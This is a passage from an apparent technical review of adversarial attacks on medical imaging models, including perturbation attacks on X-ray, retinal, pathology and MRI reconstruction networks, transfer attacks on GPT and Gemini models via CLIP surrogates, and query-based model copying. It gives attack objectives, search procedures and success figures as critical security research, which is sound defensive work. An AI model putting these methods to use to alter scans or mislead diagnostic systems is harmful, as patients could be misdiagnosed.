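Ma and colleagues favour the explanation that the networks are too large for the job. ResNet-50 was designed to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Partway through the network, medical images produced much simpler patterns of activity than photographs did, and they infer that a complex network trained on a simple task has a steep loss. They didn't test this by training a smaller network on the same images.

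Chest X-ray models became easier to fool as the number of possible findings increased. The fast gradient sign method, with a perturbation of 0.3/255, reduced accuracy to 16.3% with two possible findings, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four. Accuracy perhaps fell because each added label gave the model another possible wrong answer.

### Easy to fool and easy to catch

Ma and colleagues also found that the altered images were easy to detect. They trained detectors on the network's internal activity, and one that used only the second-last layer separated clean from altered images with an AUC above 0.98 for every attack and every task. A detector trained only on images from the fast gradient sign method recognised the other three attacks perfectly. On ordinary photographs, such detectors often score below 0.80 against some attacks.

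Their explanation is that a lesion usually takes up a small part of a medical image, so a clean image activates only a small part of the network's internal map. The attack disturbs activity far outside the lesion, so the disturbance stands out.

However, none of these attacks was designed to avoid the detector. An attacker with full knowledge may well have the detector's weights too, and could then run an adaptive attack that lowers the chance of detection while raising the model's error. Ma and colleagues suggest that changes concentrated in the diseased region might fool both the detector and the model. Detectors also raise false alarms. In a hospital that takes 100,000 images a year, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean images raises 1,000 alarms, possibly none of them from a real attack.

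### What counts as a wrong answer

A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, and radiologists often disagree about which ones. In 2023, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues argued in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* that earlier tests had ignored this. Of the 16 studies they reviewed, including those of Finlayson and Ma, nine reduced the task to two labels, nine used a single network design, and all drew their images from a single dataset.

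The label that an attack is supposed to overturn can be doubtful. In CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, a program labeled each disease as present, absent or uncertain based on radiologists' written reports. Accuracy scores also count all errors equally, although confusing two diseases with the same treatment does less harm than confusing two with different treatments.

Ghamizi and colleagues then ran a larger test, with three datasets, seven models and 18 diseases. Six of the models were DenseNet-121 networks, each trained on a different collection of X-rays, and the seventh was a ResNet-50. They scored each model on whether the disease it assigned the highest probability was correct, and on how many of its top three matched the correct diseases. The table gives the scores of the six DenseNet models on images from the NIH collection, after 25 steps of projected gradient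 descent with $\varepsilon = 1/255$.

| Model's training data | Top disease, attack uses the model's own gradient | Top disease, attack uses another model's gradient | Top three, own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8% | 15.7–15.8% | 21.4% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 1.3–1.4% | 6.3% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 9.0–10.0% | 34.9% |
| MIMIC | 8.2% | 8.0–8.5% | 27.9% |
| RSNA | 8.1% | 7.1–7.3% | 21.2% |
| NIH, CheXpert and PadChest | 4.8% | 2.3–2.5% | 32.1% |

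The paper concludes that earlier claims of a 100% success rate are "far from true" and that some models resist attack. Its results don't really support the second conclusion, because it doesn't report how the models scored on unaltered images, so readers can't tell how far the scores fell. It also hardly mattered which model's gradient the attack used. An attack with full knowledge of the model should do clearly better, yet for four of the six models, at least some gradients from other models did more damage than the model's own. One possible explanation is that the attack barely changed the scores.

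The top-disease accuracy rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as $\varepsilon$ increased, which also suggests that the attack wasn't working properly. An attacker who is allowed larger changes can still make small ones, so a well-run attack can't get worse with a larger limit. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps were too few.

Their second attack was more damaging. They counted how often each pair of diseases occurs together in the NIH data, then altered each image to make the model predict diseases that rarely accompany its original prediction. For example, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) seldom occurs with infiltration (a hazy area in the lung). The attack cut the NIH model's top-disease accuracy to 2.7%, and the combined model's top-three accuracy from 32.1% to 11.1%. Rarity is a rough proxy for harm, because two diseases that seldom occur together may still need the same treatment, and missing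 a collapsed lung is dangerous whatever the model reports instead.

The comparison between network designs has some bearing on Ma and colleagues' idea about oversized networks. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, roughly three times as many as DenseNet-121. When both had trained on the combined data, the smaller network kept a higher top-disease accuracy on NIH and CheXpert images and a lower one on PadChest images. That is weak evidence, given the problems with the scores, but it doesn't look like a strong effect of size. (Ghamizi and colleagues also describe Ma's models as less vulnerable with more labels, which is the reverse of what Ma's figures show.)

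Some newer work drops the strict limit on pixel changes. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses a text-guided image generator to examine whether an altered X-ray can remain plausible to a radiologist even if it differs more from the original. If the generator changes the anatomy, the result is closer to a forgery and might fool the radiologist as well as the model.

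### Altering the scan before it becomes an image

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, and software reconstructs a picture from them. To save time, the scanner usually takes fewer measurements than the picture has pixels, so many pictures fit the same data and the software must select one. Neural networks do this well because they have been trained on thousands of scans. An attack on the reconstruction changes the measurements to produce false detail in the picture, visible to everyone who looks at it, including the radiologist.

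Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, attacked two reconstruction networks, UNet and E2E-VarNet, on a public set of knee and brain scans. Write $z$ for the measurements, $F$ for the network and $F(z)$ for the normal picture. They drew a short white line in the middle of $F(z)$ to make a target picture $y_t$, and marked the area of the line with a mask $m$. They then looked for the alteration $\delta$ that minimises

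$$\frac{\|m\odot(F(z+\delta)-y_t)\|^2}{\|m\|_1}+\frac{\|(1-m)\odot(F(z+\delta)-F(z))\|^2}{\|1-m\|_1}.$$

The first term is small when the line appears, and the second is small when the rest of the picture is unchanged. They limited $\delta$ to $10^{-6}$ in the units of the raw measurements, which isn't comparable with a limit on pixels.

When reconstructed with a plain mathematical transform instead of a network, the clean and altered measurements produced nearly identical images, with a structural similarity of about 1.00, where 1 means identical. With UNet, the similarity fell to an average of 0.68 for brains and 0.82 for knees scanned with several receiver coils. With E2E-VarNet, it fell less, to 0.98 and 0.93. Comparing the network's image with one from a classical method didn't reveal the attack, because the scores for clean and altered scans overlapped almost completely.

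Besides drawing a line, the attack often distorted the anatomy in the image. Buğday and colleagues found false folds in brains and changes in the shape of knee joints. They judged such distortions plausible enough to mislead an expert, but did not ask radiologists. In practice, a badly distorted image might just lead someone to repeat the scan.

They also conclude that false structures can easily arise from ordinary noise. This doesn't follow, because they used the network's gradient to compute the pattern, and random noise of the same size usually has far less effect, as in the pneumonia example above. Small patient movements may be a more realistic worry. In *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) attacked the same two types of network with small rotations as well as noise, aiming at the regions that matter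 for diagnosis. They found that relevant information could be lost.

Researchers disagree about whether neural networks are to blame for instability in MRI reconstruction. *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) attacked conventional methods, which use no deep learning, and found large instabilities in those too. A review, *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), found no conclusive evidence that the networks are more sensitive than conventional methods in the worst case. Buğday and colleagues lean towards blaming the networks but accept that the question is open.

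Where the attacker has to intervene also depends on the type of attack. *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (2020) argues that researchers should study changes to the measurements rather than the image. Raw measurements usually stay on the scanner or the computer attached to it, so access to the PACS wouldn't be enough to change them.

### Transformers and foundation models

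ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks from the 2010s. Many newer medical models are transformers, and some are foundation models, which developers train on a very large collection of images and then adapt to many tasks. In 2025 tests, most of these newer models failed about as badly as the older ones.

Earlier studies had found that vision transformers resist typical attacks better than convolutional networks. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (Shams, Islam and colleagues, 2025) describes a different attack. A transformer converts each image into a list of numbers, its representation, which a small classifier turns into a diagnosis. The attack alters each image so that its representation moves towards that of an image with a different diagnosis. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, it reduced the accuracy of a transformer that grades diabetic retinopathy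 from 81.3% to about 5%. On a second retinal dataset, with only two labels, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 27%.

They don't state the intensity scale, but the average distortion they report for the first dataset works out at roughly two grey levels per pixel. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.10 made almost no difference. A second transformer, which classifies skin lesions, did better, with its accuracy falling from about 74% to 51.5% at the larger limit.

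Foundation models for pathology turn small pieces of a tissue slide into representations that other software can use. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used images of colorectal tissue to compute a single noise pattern for attacking one such model, UNI2-h. They optimised the pattern to make the representations of the altered and clean images as different as possible, without aiming at any particular diagnosis. When they added it to images they hadn't used before, a classifier built on UNI2-h got 12.27% right. With nine tissue classes, guessing would score about 11%.

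The attacker needs the weights only once to compute such a pattern, and can then add it to any image. Wang and colleagues computed the pattern from the foundation model's weights, without using the classifier on top of it. If a company builds its product on a foundation model that anyone can download, an attacker may therefore have most of what they need without access to the product. The pattern was weaker on tumour images from a separate collection, where accuracy dropped by only about 20% across the models the researchers tested.

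Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, also appear vulnerable. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) tested medical models of this kind that had done well on clean images from several types of scan, and projected gradient descent reduced their overall accuracy to about 25–26%.

*Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) reports the one counterexample. In its tests on CLIPSeg, a model that outlines whatever part of an image a written phrase describes, both the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent made the outlines only slightly less accurate. Perhaps an outline is harder to ruin than a single label, since it depends on decisions about thousands of pixels. But a weak attack on a fragile model would give the same result, and the study covered only one model.

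### From the network's input to the hospital's file

A successful attack with full knowledge proves that a small, harmful change exists for that model and image, but a failed attack does not prove that none exists, because a better attack might have found one. The experiments therefore measure a model's worst-case sensitivity. They provide no evidence on how often an attacker could obtain the weights and feed an altered image directly to the network, since the researchers start with that access. Ghamizi and colleagues consider it unrealistic that an attacker would have a particular hospital's model, while Levy and colleagues expect the attacker to buy the product and extract the model from it. The experimental results would be the same whichever group is right.

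The researchers also skip the image processing that any real attacker would face. Ma and colleagues cropped their images to 224 by 224 pixels before attacking them, but a hospital's X-ray is often more than 2,000 pixels on each side, and the product shrinks it and adjusts its brightness before the network receives it. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so a pattern added to the full-size file may partly disappear. An attacker with the whole product can include these steps when computing the gradient, but one who has only the weights has to guess them.

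## Laboratory attacks with partial knowledge of the model

An attacker who lacks the weights can develop the alteration on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the target, which requires no contact with the target before the attack. Without a surrogate, the attacker can query the target many times and use its answers to improve the alteration gradually.

Attackers with partial knowledge differ a great deal. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks of this kind on image classifiers and sorts them by whether the attacker can query the target, how much each answer reveals, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. A former employee who knows a product's architecture and the source of its training images is much better placed than someone who knows only that it reads chest X-rays, so the first attacker's success rate is a poor guide to the second's.

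### Transfer in three specialties

Bortsova and colleagues provide the most complete evidence on how attacks transfer between medical imaging models. They used public collections of 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 image patches from lymph-node slides. On each collection, they trained models with two common architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. The retinal models were trained to detect diabetic retinopathy serious enough for referral, the X-ray models to detect 14 findings, and the tissue models to detect cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They assumed the attacker could not query the target model.

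They tried six perturbation sizes and chose $\varepsilon = 0.02$ on a scale from −1 to 1, about two and a half grey levels out of 255. It was the largest size at which the changes still looked subtle in all three kinds of image. The lead authors judged this themselves by comparing the original and altered images side by side. At this size, they could see faint changes in the X-rays and almost none in the other two kinds.

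A fall in AUC after an attack might only mean that the model is sensitive to noise. To check, the researchers randomly shuffled each adversarial pattern's values among the pixels. The shuffled pattern changes the image by exactly as much as the original but lacks the arrangement derived from the gradient. These are the AUCs for models trained from random starting weights.

| Images | No attack | One-step attack | Projected gradient descent | One-step pattern, shuffled |
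|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Tissue slides | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

The shuffled noise had almost no effect, so the damage came from how the noise was arranged. This is not entirely true for larger changes, since at $\varepsilon = 0.06$ the shuffled one-step pattern alone lowered the retinal AUC to 0.73.

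An AUC near 0.5 would ruin a screening programme, but it doesn't let the attacker control a particular patient's result. With the weights, Finlayson and colleagues made their models misclassify every image, but an attacker who relies on transfer can't be sure that one specific X-ray will be misread.

The one-step attack also harmed the retinal models more than projected gradient descent did, the reverse of what usually happens when the attacker has the weights. The extra steps probably fit the alteration more closely to peculiarities of the surrogate that the target doesn't share.

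Bortsova and colleagues found that without the model's weights, the changes to the images became visible before the attack reached its full strength. They contrast this with the work of Ma and colleagues, who had the weights and concluded that medical models are easier to attack than models for ordinary photographs. Medical models may therefore not be as easy to attack as that work suggested.

### How alike the two models have to be

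In the experiments above, the surrogate and the target had trained on the same images. Bortsova and colleagues then varied what the two models had in common. They split each training collection randomly into halves, with no patient in both, and trained the target on one half. They trained the surrogate on the same half, on the other half, or on a quarter of the collection taken from the other half. They also compared models that started from random weights with models pretrained on ImageNet. The AUCs below are averages over the one-step attack and projected gradient descent, both with $\varepsilon = 0.02$.

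| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pretrained on ImageNet** | | | |
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same data | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different architecture, same data | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **Both from random weights** | | | |
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, different data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
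| Different architecture, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, different data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different architecture, half as much different data | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The retinal AUC of 0.00 means that, to within rounding, the target model ranked every healthy eye as more diseased than every diseased one, even though the attacker had no access to its weights. But this attacker knew everything else: the architecture, the training images and the pretraining. The attacker at the bottom of the table, who had the wrong architecture and a smaller, separate set of images, lowered the retinal AUC only from 0.86 to 0.80.

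Shared pretraining made transfer much stronger for retinal photographs, somewhat stronger for X-rays, and weaker for tissue slides. Pretraining also improved the models' ordinary performance most for retinal photographs, less for X-rays, and not at all for tissue slides. Shared starting weights can't fully explain the stronger transfer, because the retinal AUC still fell to 0.24 when the networks had different architectures and therefore different starting weights. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that networks also keep more of what they learned from ImageNet where pretraining improves performance.

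The attacker has to guess correctly how the target model was pretrained. When the target was pretrained and a surrogate of the same architecture was not, the attack lowered the target's AUC on retinal images only from 0.94 to 0.80. But the guess is easy, because pretraining on ImageNet is so common in medical imaging.

The experiments do not include the case closest to many commercial products, a pretrained target that learned from a large private collection. The most similar test used targets with small training sets (about 3,900 images for the retinal models). The retinal AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 with pretraining and barely changed without it. When the pretrained surrogate had a different architecture from the target, the AUC fell to 0.45, still a serious failure. The AUC of pretrained X-ray models fell less, from 0.69 to 0.58 with the same architecture and to 0.62 with a different one.

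Even the "different" data came from the same public collection, so the images shared sources and labelling style. A company's private images would probably differ more from those an attacker can find, so attacks might well transfer less effectively than these figures suggest.

Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of security-critical products consider avoiding pretraining, standard architectures and public data, and that they disclose less about their designs. They acknowledge that this may reduce accuracy and advise it only where the loss is small. The loss was substantial for retinal photographs, where dropping pretraining lowered the clean AUC from 0.94 to 0.86 with the larger training set and from 0.88 to 0.61 with the smaller one. Few hospitals would accept a much less accurate model in return for some protection against an attack that may never happen.

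### The same images with and without the weights

A study of COVID-19 models suggests that attacks do much less damage when the attacker lacks the target model's weights. In *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022) trained VGG-19, an older 19-layer network, to sort chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia and COVID-19. The one-step attack cut its accuracy from 91% to 8%. They then gave the altered images to COVID-Net, a network that other researchers had designed for this task, and its accuracy fell from 87% to 64%. Projected gradient descent had similar effects, reducing accuracy to 8% for VGG-19 and 67% for COVID-Net.

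The two falls, of 83 and 23 percentage points, are for different networks, so the difference between them isn't due only to the attacker lacking the weights. COVID-Net might be more robust than VGG-19, but Kansal and colleagues didn't test this by attacking it with its own gradient. They also had no shuffled control, and with changes of up to 8 units (apparently grey levels), ordinary noise may account for some of the 23 points. Both networks were trained on the same public dataset, which should help the attack transfer. Still, the modest fall is consistent with what Bortsova and colleagues found for X-ray models of different architectures.

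A study of segmentation, in which a network outlines organs, offers a cleaner comparison. In *Adversarial Heart Attack*, Bortsova, Dubost and colleagues (2021) tried to make a network outline the heart on a chest X-ray as a heart symbol while leaving its outlines of the lungs and collarbones unchanged. They measured success by intersection over union, the area two outlines share divided by the area they cover together, so 100% is a perfect match.

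With the weights and $\varepsilon = 0.04$ (again on a scale from −1 to 1), the network's outline matched a small heart symbol at 97.8%. That is closer than its outline of the real heart on clean images, which matched the radiographic truth at 87.3%. The surrogate for the attack without the weights had the same architecture and the same training procedure, and it shared 77 of its 100 training images with the target. The match with the symbol was then 36.8%, and the network went on outlining the real heart at 84.0%. (The 36.8% is no sign of partial success, since the symbol lay on top of the heart and overlapped with it anyway.)

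Increasing the noise to $\varepsilon = 0.16$, about 20 grey levels out of 255, ruined the outline of the real heart, leaving a match of 22.0%, but didn't make it look any more like the symbol. An untargeted attack, which only had to spoil the outlines, did transfer at these noise levels. It lowered the average match over all five structures from 90.3% to 74.7% at $\varepsilon = 0.04$ and to 12.7% at $\varepsilon = 0.16$.

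So an attack built on a surrogate nearly identical to the target could make the target's output wrong but couldn't control what the error was. This limit matters most for models that measure things. An attacker who wants a tumour to appear 20% smaller needs a particular wrong outline, and a radiologist would probably notice a ragged one. The limit doesn't matter for a classifier with only two labels, because it has only one wrong answer to give.

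*Adversarial Heart Attack* concludes that the risk of targeted manipulation is limited as long as attackers can't learn the weights. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the experiment supports, since it used 20 test images, one surrogate at a time, and plain projected gradient descent. The paper mentions methods designed to transfer better, but the experiment didn't include them.

### Searching with queries

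In *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, Koga and Takemoto (2021) used queries to find a single reusable noise pattern, the kind Wang and colleagues computed from a pathology model's weights.

The method is simple trial and error. It starts with no pattern, $\delta = 0$, and a batch of images. In each round it picks a smooth wave pattern at random and adds a little of it to $\delta$ to make a candidate $\delta'$. Write $c(x)$ for the label that the model gives to the clean image $x$, and $p$ for the model's confidence in a label. The method keeps the candidate if

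$$\sum_x p\big(c(x)\mid x+\delta'\big) < \sum_x p\big(c(x)\mid x+\delta\big),$$

that is, if it lowers the model's total confidence in its original answers. Otherwise it tries subtracting the wave instead, and if that doesn't help either, it moves on to another one. To push images towards a chosen label, the method keeps the changes that raise the model's confidence in that label.

Koga and Takemoto tested this on skin photographs, cross-sectional scans of the retina and chest X-rays, with three network architectures for each. On skin photographs that they hadn't used in the search, the best patterns changed 72% to 79% of the networks' answers, while random patterns of the same size changed 5% to 14%. The figure was lower on X-rays, at 42% to 52%, because the pattern made the networks classify almost every image as pneumonia, and half of the patients already had pneumonia.

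The results of targeted attacks depended heavily on the target label. The table gives the range across the three architectures.

| Images | Chosen label | Images given that label | With a random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Pneumonia | 92–98% | 42–49% |
| Chest X-rays | Normal | 54–97% | 52–58% |
| Retinal scans | Abnormal blood vessels | 92–98% | 25% |
| Retinal scans | Normal | 25–29% | 27–28% |
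| Skin photographs | Melanoma | 61–81% | 8–11% |
| Skin photographs | Benign mole | 64–80% | 65–72% |

The attack always succeeded in making healthy patients look ill, but it mostly failed to make ill patients look healthy. The one clear exception was a VGG-16 network that classified 97% of X-rays as normal under attack. Koga and Takemoto offer two explanations: queries give the attacker less information than the weights would, and the skin collection contains so many benign moles that the attack could add few more benign classifications. The second explanation doesn't apply to the retinal scans and X-rays, where the classes were balanced. The attack would be more useful for billing for unnecessary treatment than for causing a cancer to be missed.

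Koga and Takemoto probably used larger perturbations than Bortsova and colleagues did. For the retinal scans, they allowed 8% of the brightest pixel's typical value, which is about 20 grey levels if that pixel is close to white. They describe the patterns as almost imperceptible.

Koga and Takemoto's method needs a large number of queries by hospital standards, though they describe it as efficient. The search ran for up to 5,000 rounds, and each round tested one or two candidates on every image in the batch. That makes up to two million queries with 200 X-rays and up to ten million with 1,000 skin photographs. At a tenth of a second per query, the X-ray search could take more than two days and the skin search nearly twelve. Koga and Takemoto argue that this matters little because the attacker has to run the search only once. Smaller batches also worked to some extent. With 100 skin photographs,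 the pattern still changed more than half of the answers from two networks and about 30% of those from the third.

A company that runs its model as a cloud service could notice and limit two million queries from one account, but it has no such control over a copy installed on the attacker's own computer. Suya and colleagues' clearest example of unlimited querying is a model that runs inside an encrypted enclave on the attacker's hardware. Encryption prevents the attacker from stealing the weights, but the attacker can still query the model without limit and carry out this attack.

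Returning only hard labels would block the attack, at least in this form, because it relies on small drops in the model's confidence from one round to the next. Other methods can find adversarial images from hard labels alone, by starting with a large alteration and shrinking it while the answer stays wrong. Koga and Takemoto didn't test whether a reusable pattern can be found that way.

### General-purpose models shown medical images

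People also ask general-purpose vision-language models, such as the GPT and Gemini models, what is wrong in medical images. Attacks on these models concern informal use more than authorised products, since Mesko found no generative AI on the FDA's list. The models' developers keep the weights on their own servers, but the image encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into numbers, may resemble encoders that anyone can download. Attackers usually use CLIP, a family of public models that match pictures with captions, as the surrogate.

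In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to caption each image and CLIP to find the areas the caption described, then put most of the alteration there. They tested this on 100 chest X-rays, split evenly among normal lungs, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity, with an average perturbation size of 8/255. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to choose one of the four labels, and report that the attack succeeded on 61% of the images.

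That figure is hard to interpret because they counted a wrong diagnosis as a success but don't report how often GPT-4.1 was wrong on the unaltered X-rays. A model that guesses among four labels is wrong 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1 isn't specialized for chest X-rays, so its error rate may already have been high. They do report a "success rate" for unaltered images in their tests on ordinary photographs, and it averages 17.5%. The labels also overlap, because their instructions to GPT-4.1 define lung opacity as any abnormal opacity, which would include those that COVID-19 causes. In the example they print, the answer changes from lung opacity to COVID-19, both with high confidence. A change from COVID-19 to normal would be better evidence of danger.

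Their tests on photographs are more informative about transfer. When they attacked LLaVA, an open vision-language model, using LLaVA's own CLIP encoder as the surrogate, they spoiled 55.4% of its captions. This fell to 36.6% with a smaller CLIP encoder and to 19.6% with an unrelated encoder, DINOv2. Bortsova and colleagues found the same pattern in medical classifiers.

A stronger attack can make up for a poor match between surrogate and target. When Zhang and colleagues used a single surrogate against GPT-4o, they succeeded on at most about 20% of photographs, even at 16/255. When they attacked three CLIP models at once and randomly varied the input at each step, they reached 80.0% on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% on GPT-5.4. Another vision-language model judged whether each caption still fitted the picture. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 show no sign that the newer model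 resists such attacks better. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this stronger attack on X-rays.

Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, take nearly the opposite approach with an attack called MedFocusLeak. They first outline the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis, then leave it untouched and add noise only to square patches of the background. Using four CLIP models as surrogates, they compute noise that makes the encoder represent those patches similarly to a picture containing the text of a false diagnosis. A second term in the calculation rewards noise that draws the model's attention away from the diseased area.

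They tested it on 1,000 images of six types, at 16/255, against GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four open models. GPT-4 scored how far the findings for the altered image departed from those for the clean one. The average was 0.79 for InternVL and 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL, both open. GPT-5 scored 0.46 on X-rays, 0.49 on MRI scans and mammograms, and 0.51 on close-ups of skin. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were similar. BioMedLlama-Vision, an open model specialised in medicine, scored 0.93 on MRI scans but only 0.29 on mammograms. In one case, a model that had reported a possible brain tumour described the altered scan as completely normal.

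The judge compared two answers from the same model, and the clean answer used as the baseline could already have been wrong. The scores therefore aren't error rates, and 0.46 doesn't mean that GPT-5 misdiagnosed 46% of the patients. The ultrasound results are weaker still, because the paper labels the GPT-5 column (0.45) "predicted", which may mean that nobody measured it.

The claim that the changes are imperceptible is also doubtful. Three medical interns rated how well the altered images had kept their quality, on a scale where 3 means noticeable changes that still allow a reading and 5 means indistinguishable from the original. Their average rating was 3.5, which is better than the 3.1 and 1.5 they gave two earlier attacks but suggests that they could often see the changes. When Ghosh and colleagues halved the perturbation size, the attack became less effective, and its score against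 Gemini dropped from 0.48 to 0.34.

OpenAI and Google have since replaced every commercial model in these experiments (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro), so the results may not apply to their current models. Results on open models can stay relevant for longer, because a developer who has built software on a downloaded version can keep using it for years.

### Criticism of how researchers test these attacks

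Suya and colleagues found that researchers often compare a new attack with older ones that assume the attacker knows less, which makes the new one look better than it is. In one case, they added surrogate models to the older attack, and the result overturned the newer paper's claim that its attack performed best. They also object to comparing attacks by the number of steps, since a real attacker cares about time and some attacks can run many more steps in an hour.

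Both objections apply to MedFocusLeak. The competing attacks were designed for photographs, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that MedFocusLeak takes longer to run. They write that on GPT-5 it nearly doubled the best competing attack's combined score for misleading text and image quality, from 0.225 to 0.408. The best competing score in their own table is 0.33, so the improvement seems real but smaller than they claim.

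Someone judging the risk to a hospital needs to know whether the experiments make attackers look too strong or too weak, more than which attack is best. Bortsova and colleagues point out that earlier medical studies of transfer had all trained the surrogate on exactly the same data as the target, which makes attackers look too strong. Those studies also hadn't tuned the perturbation size, which could make attackers look either too strong or too weak.

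Other research practices make attackers look too weak. Bortsova and colleagues used one surrogate at a time and averaged the results of two basic attacks, but a real attacker would use whichever worked better. Several surrogates and varied inputs can make attacks much stronger, at least on photographs. They helped Zhang and colleagues raise their success rate on GPT-4o from about 20% to 80%. An attacker may also be able to submit only the most promising of many images, which an average over a test set doesn't measure. Suya and colleagues say that researchers need better ways to pick the best candidates.

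None of these medical studies combined surrogates with queries, but Suya and colleagues describe hybrid attacks that do. In some, the attacker computes an image on a surrogate and starts the query search from it, which should take far fewer rounds than starting without one. In others, the attacker sends ordinary images to the target and trains the surrogate further on the target's outputs. This makes the surrogate increasingly similar to the target, even if the attacker began with the wrong architecture and the wrong data.

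## Experiments in copying a medical imaging model by querying it

An attacker who can query a model can also train a copy on its answers. If the attacker sends images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to the target $f$, the training adjusts the copy $g$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(g(x_i), f(x_i)\big),$$

where $L$ measures how far apart two answers are. This is ordinary training with the target's answers in place of a radiologist's labels, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the images show. Unlike exact recovery of the weights, it works on networks of clinical size, but it only produces an imitation.

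### Accuracy and agreement

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish two goals in copying a model. A thief who wants to use or sell the copy needs accuracy, meaning the copy gives the right diagnosis. An attacker who wants to compute adversarial images needs the copy to agree with the target, even on images the target gets wrong, because more adversarial images transfer to the target from a copy that behaves like it.

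Suppose the target and the copy each label 90 of 100 X-rays correctly. They agree on all 100 images if they make the same ten mistakes, but on only 80 if their mistakes are on different images.

A copy's agreement with the target on ordinary images is only a proxy for its agreement on altered ones. Its accuracy can also mislead, because a copy that diagnoses poorly may still be useful to an attacker. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that copies made for computing adversarial images are much less accurate than copies made for use, since they only have to approximate the target's decision boundaries.

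Training a copy rarely gives near-perfect agreement with the target model. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the best copy agreed with the target on only 93.4% of images, even though the attacker had all the training data and the training settings.

### Copying a retinal model with everyday photographs

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues tested an existing copying method, Knockoff Nets, on five image classifiers, one of which graded diabetic retinopathy on a five-step scale. They sent each classifier, including the retinal one, 100,000 ImageNet photographs of everyday objects and recorded the probability it returned for every class.

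The copy graded 53.5% of real retinal photographs correctly, compared with 71.1% for the target and 20% for random guessing. It therefore had 75% of its target's accuracy, while the copies of the other four models, which recognised things like birds and traffic signs, had 91% to 97%. The attack worked less well when the copy had a different architecture from the target, or when the target returned only a label, without probabilities. An attacker might well face both problems with a commercial product.

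### QueryWise

In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2024) limited the attacker to 5,000 queries, each returning only a hard label. The attacker had no access to the target's training data but could send public medical images of the right type.

The main target was RadFormer, a network that sorts ultrasound images of the gallbladder into normal, benign and malignant. Its developers trained it on 1,255 images from 218 patients. The attacker had 15,800 frames from 64 public ultrasound videos, but neighbouring frames of a video look much alike, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. The frames may resemble the target's training images more than a real attacker's would, because one of the researchers who ran the attack, Chetan Arora, had also helped to produce RadFormer and both image collections.

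The QueryWise method has two stages. In the first, the attacker sends 5,000 frames to the target model and uses the labels it returns to train a copy, called the anchor. The attacker can choose the frames at random or with k-Center, a method that selects frames unlike those already sent.

The remaining 10,800 frames have no labels from the target, but the second stage uses them anyway. The attacker trains another copy, the student, on both sets of frames. Write $y$ for the target's label, and $s$, $a$ and $t$ for the probabilities from the student, the anchor and a third network called the teacher. $H$ is the usual training loss for a label, and $D$ is a distance between two sets of probabilities. The student's losses on the two kinds of frame are

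$$\text{queried: } 0.6\,H(s,y) + 0.4\,D(s,a), \qquad \text{unqueried: } 0.5\,D(s,t) + 0.5\,D(s,a).$$

An unqueried frame counts only if the anchor's confidence in its top class is above 0.95. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. After each training step, they become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the student's, so one unusual batch of images hardly affects them.

A hard label is the same for an obvious case and a borderline one. The anchor's probabilities also indicate which classes an image resembles, and Raj and colleagues think this helps the student. But the target provides no new information in this stage, so whatever the student learns about the unqueried frames comes from the same 5,000 answers.

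RadFormer itself scored 90.16%. The copies scored as follows.

| Copy's architecture | Choice of frames | Accuracy, first stage | Agreement, first stage | Accuracy, both stages | Agreement, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random | 66.39% | 71.31% | 71.31% | 74.59% |
| ResNet-50 | k-Center | 71.31% | 68.85% | 72.95% | 80.33% |
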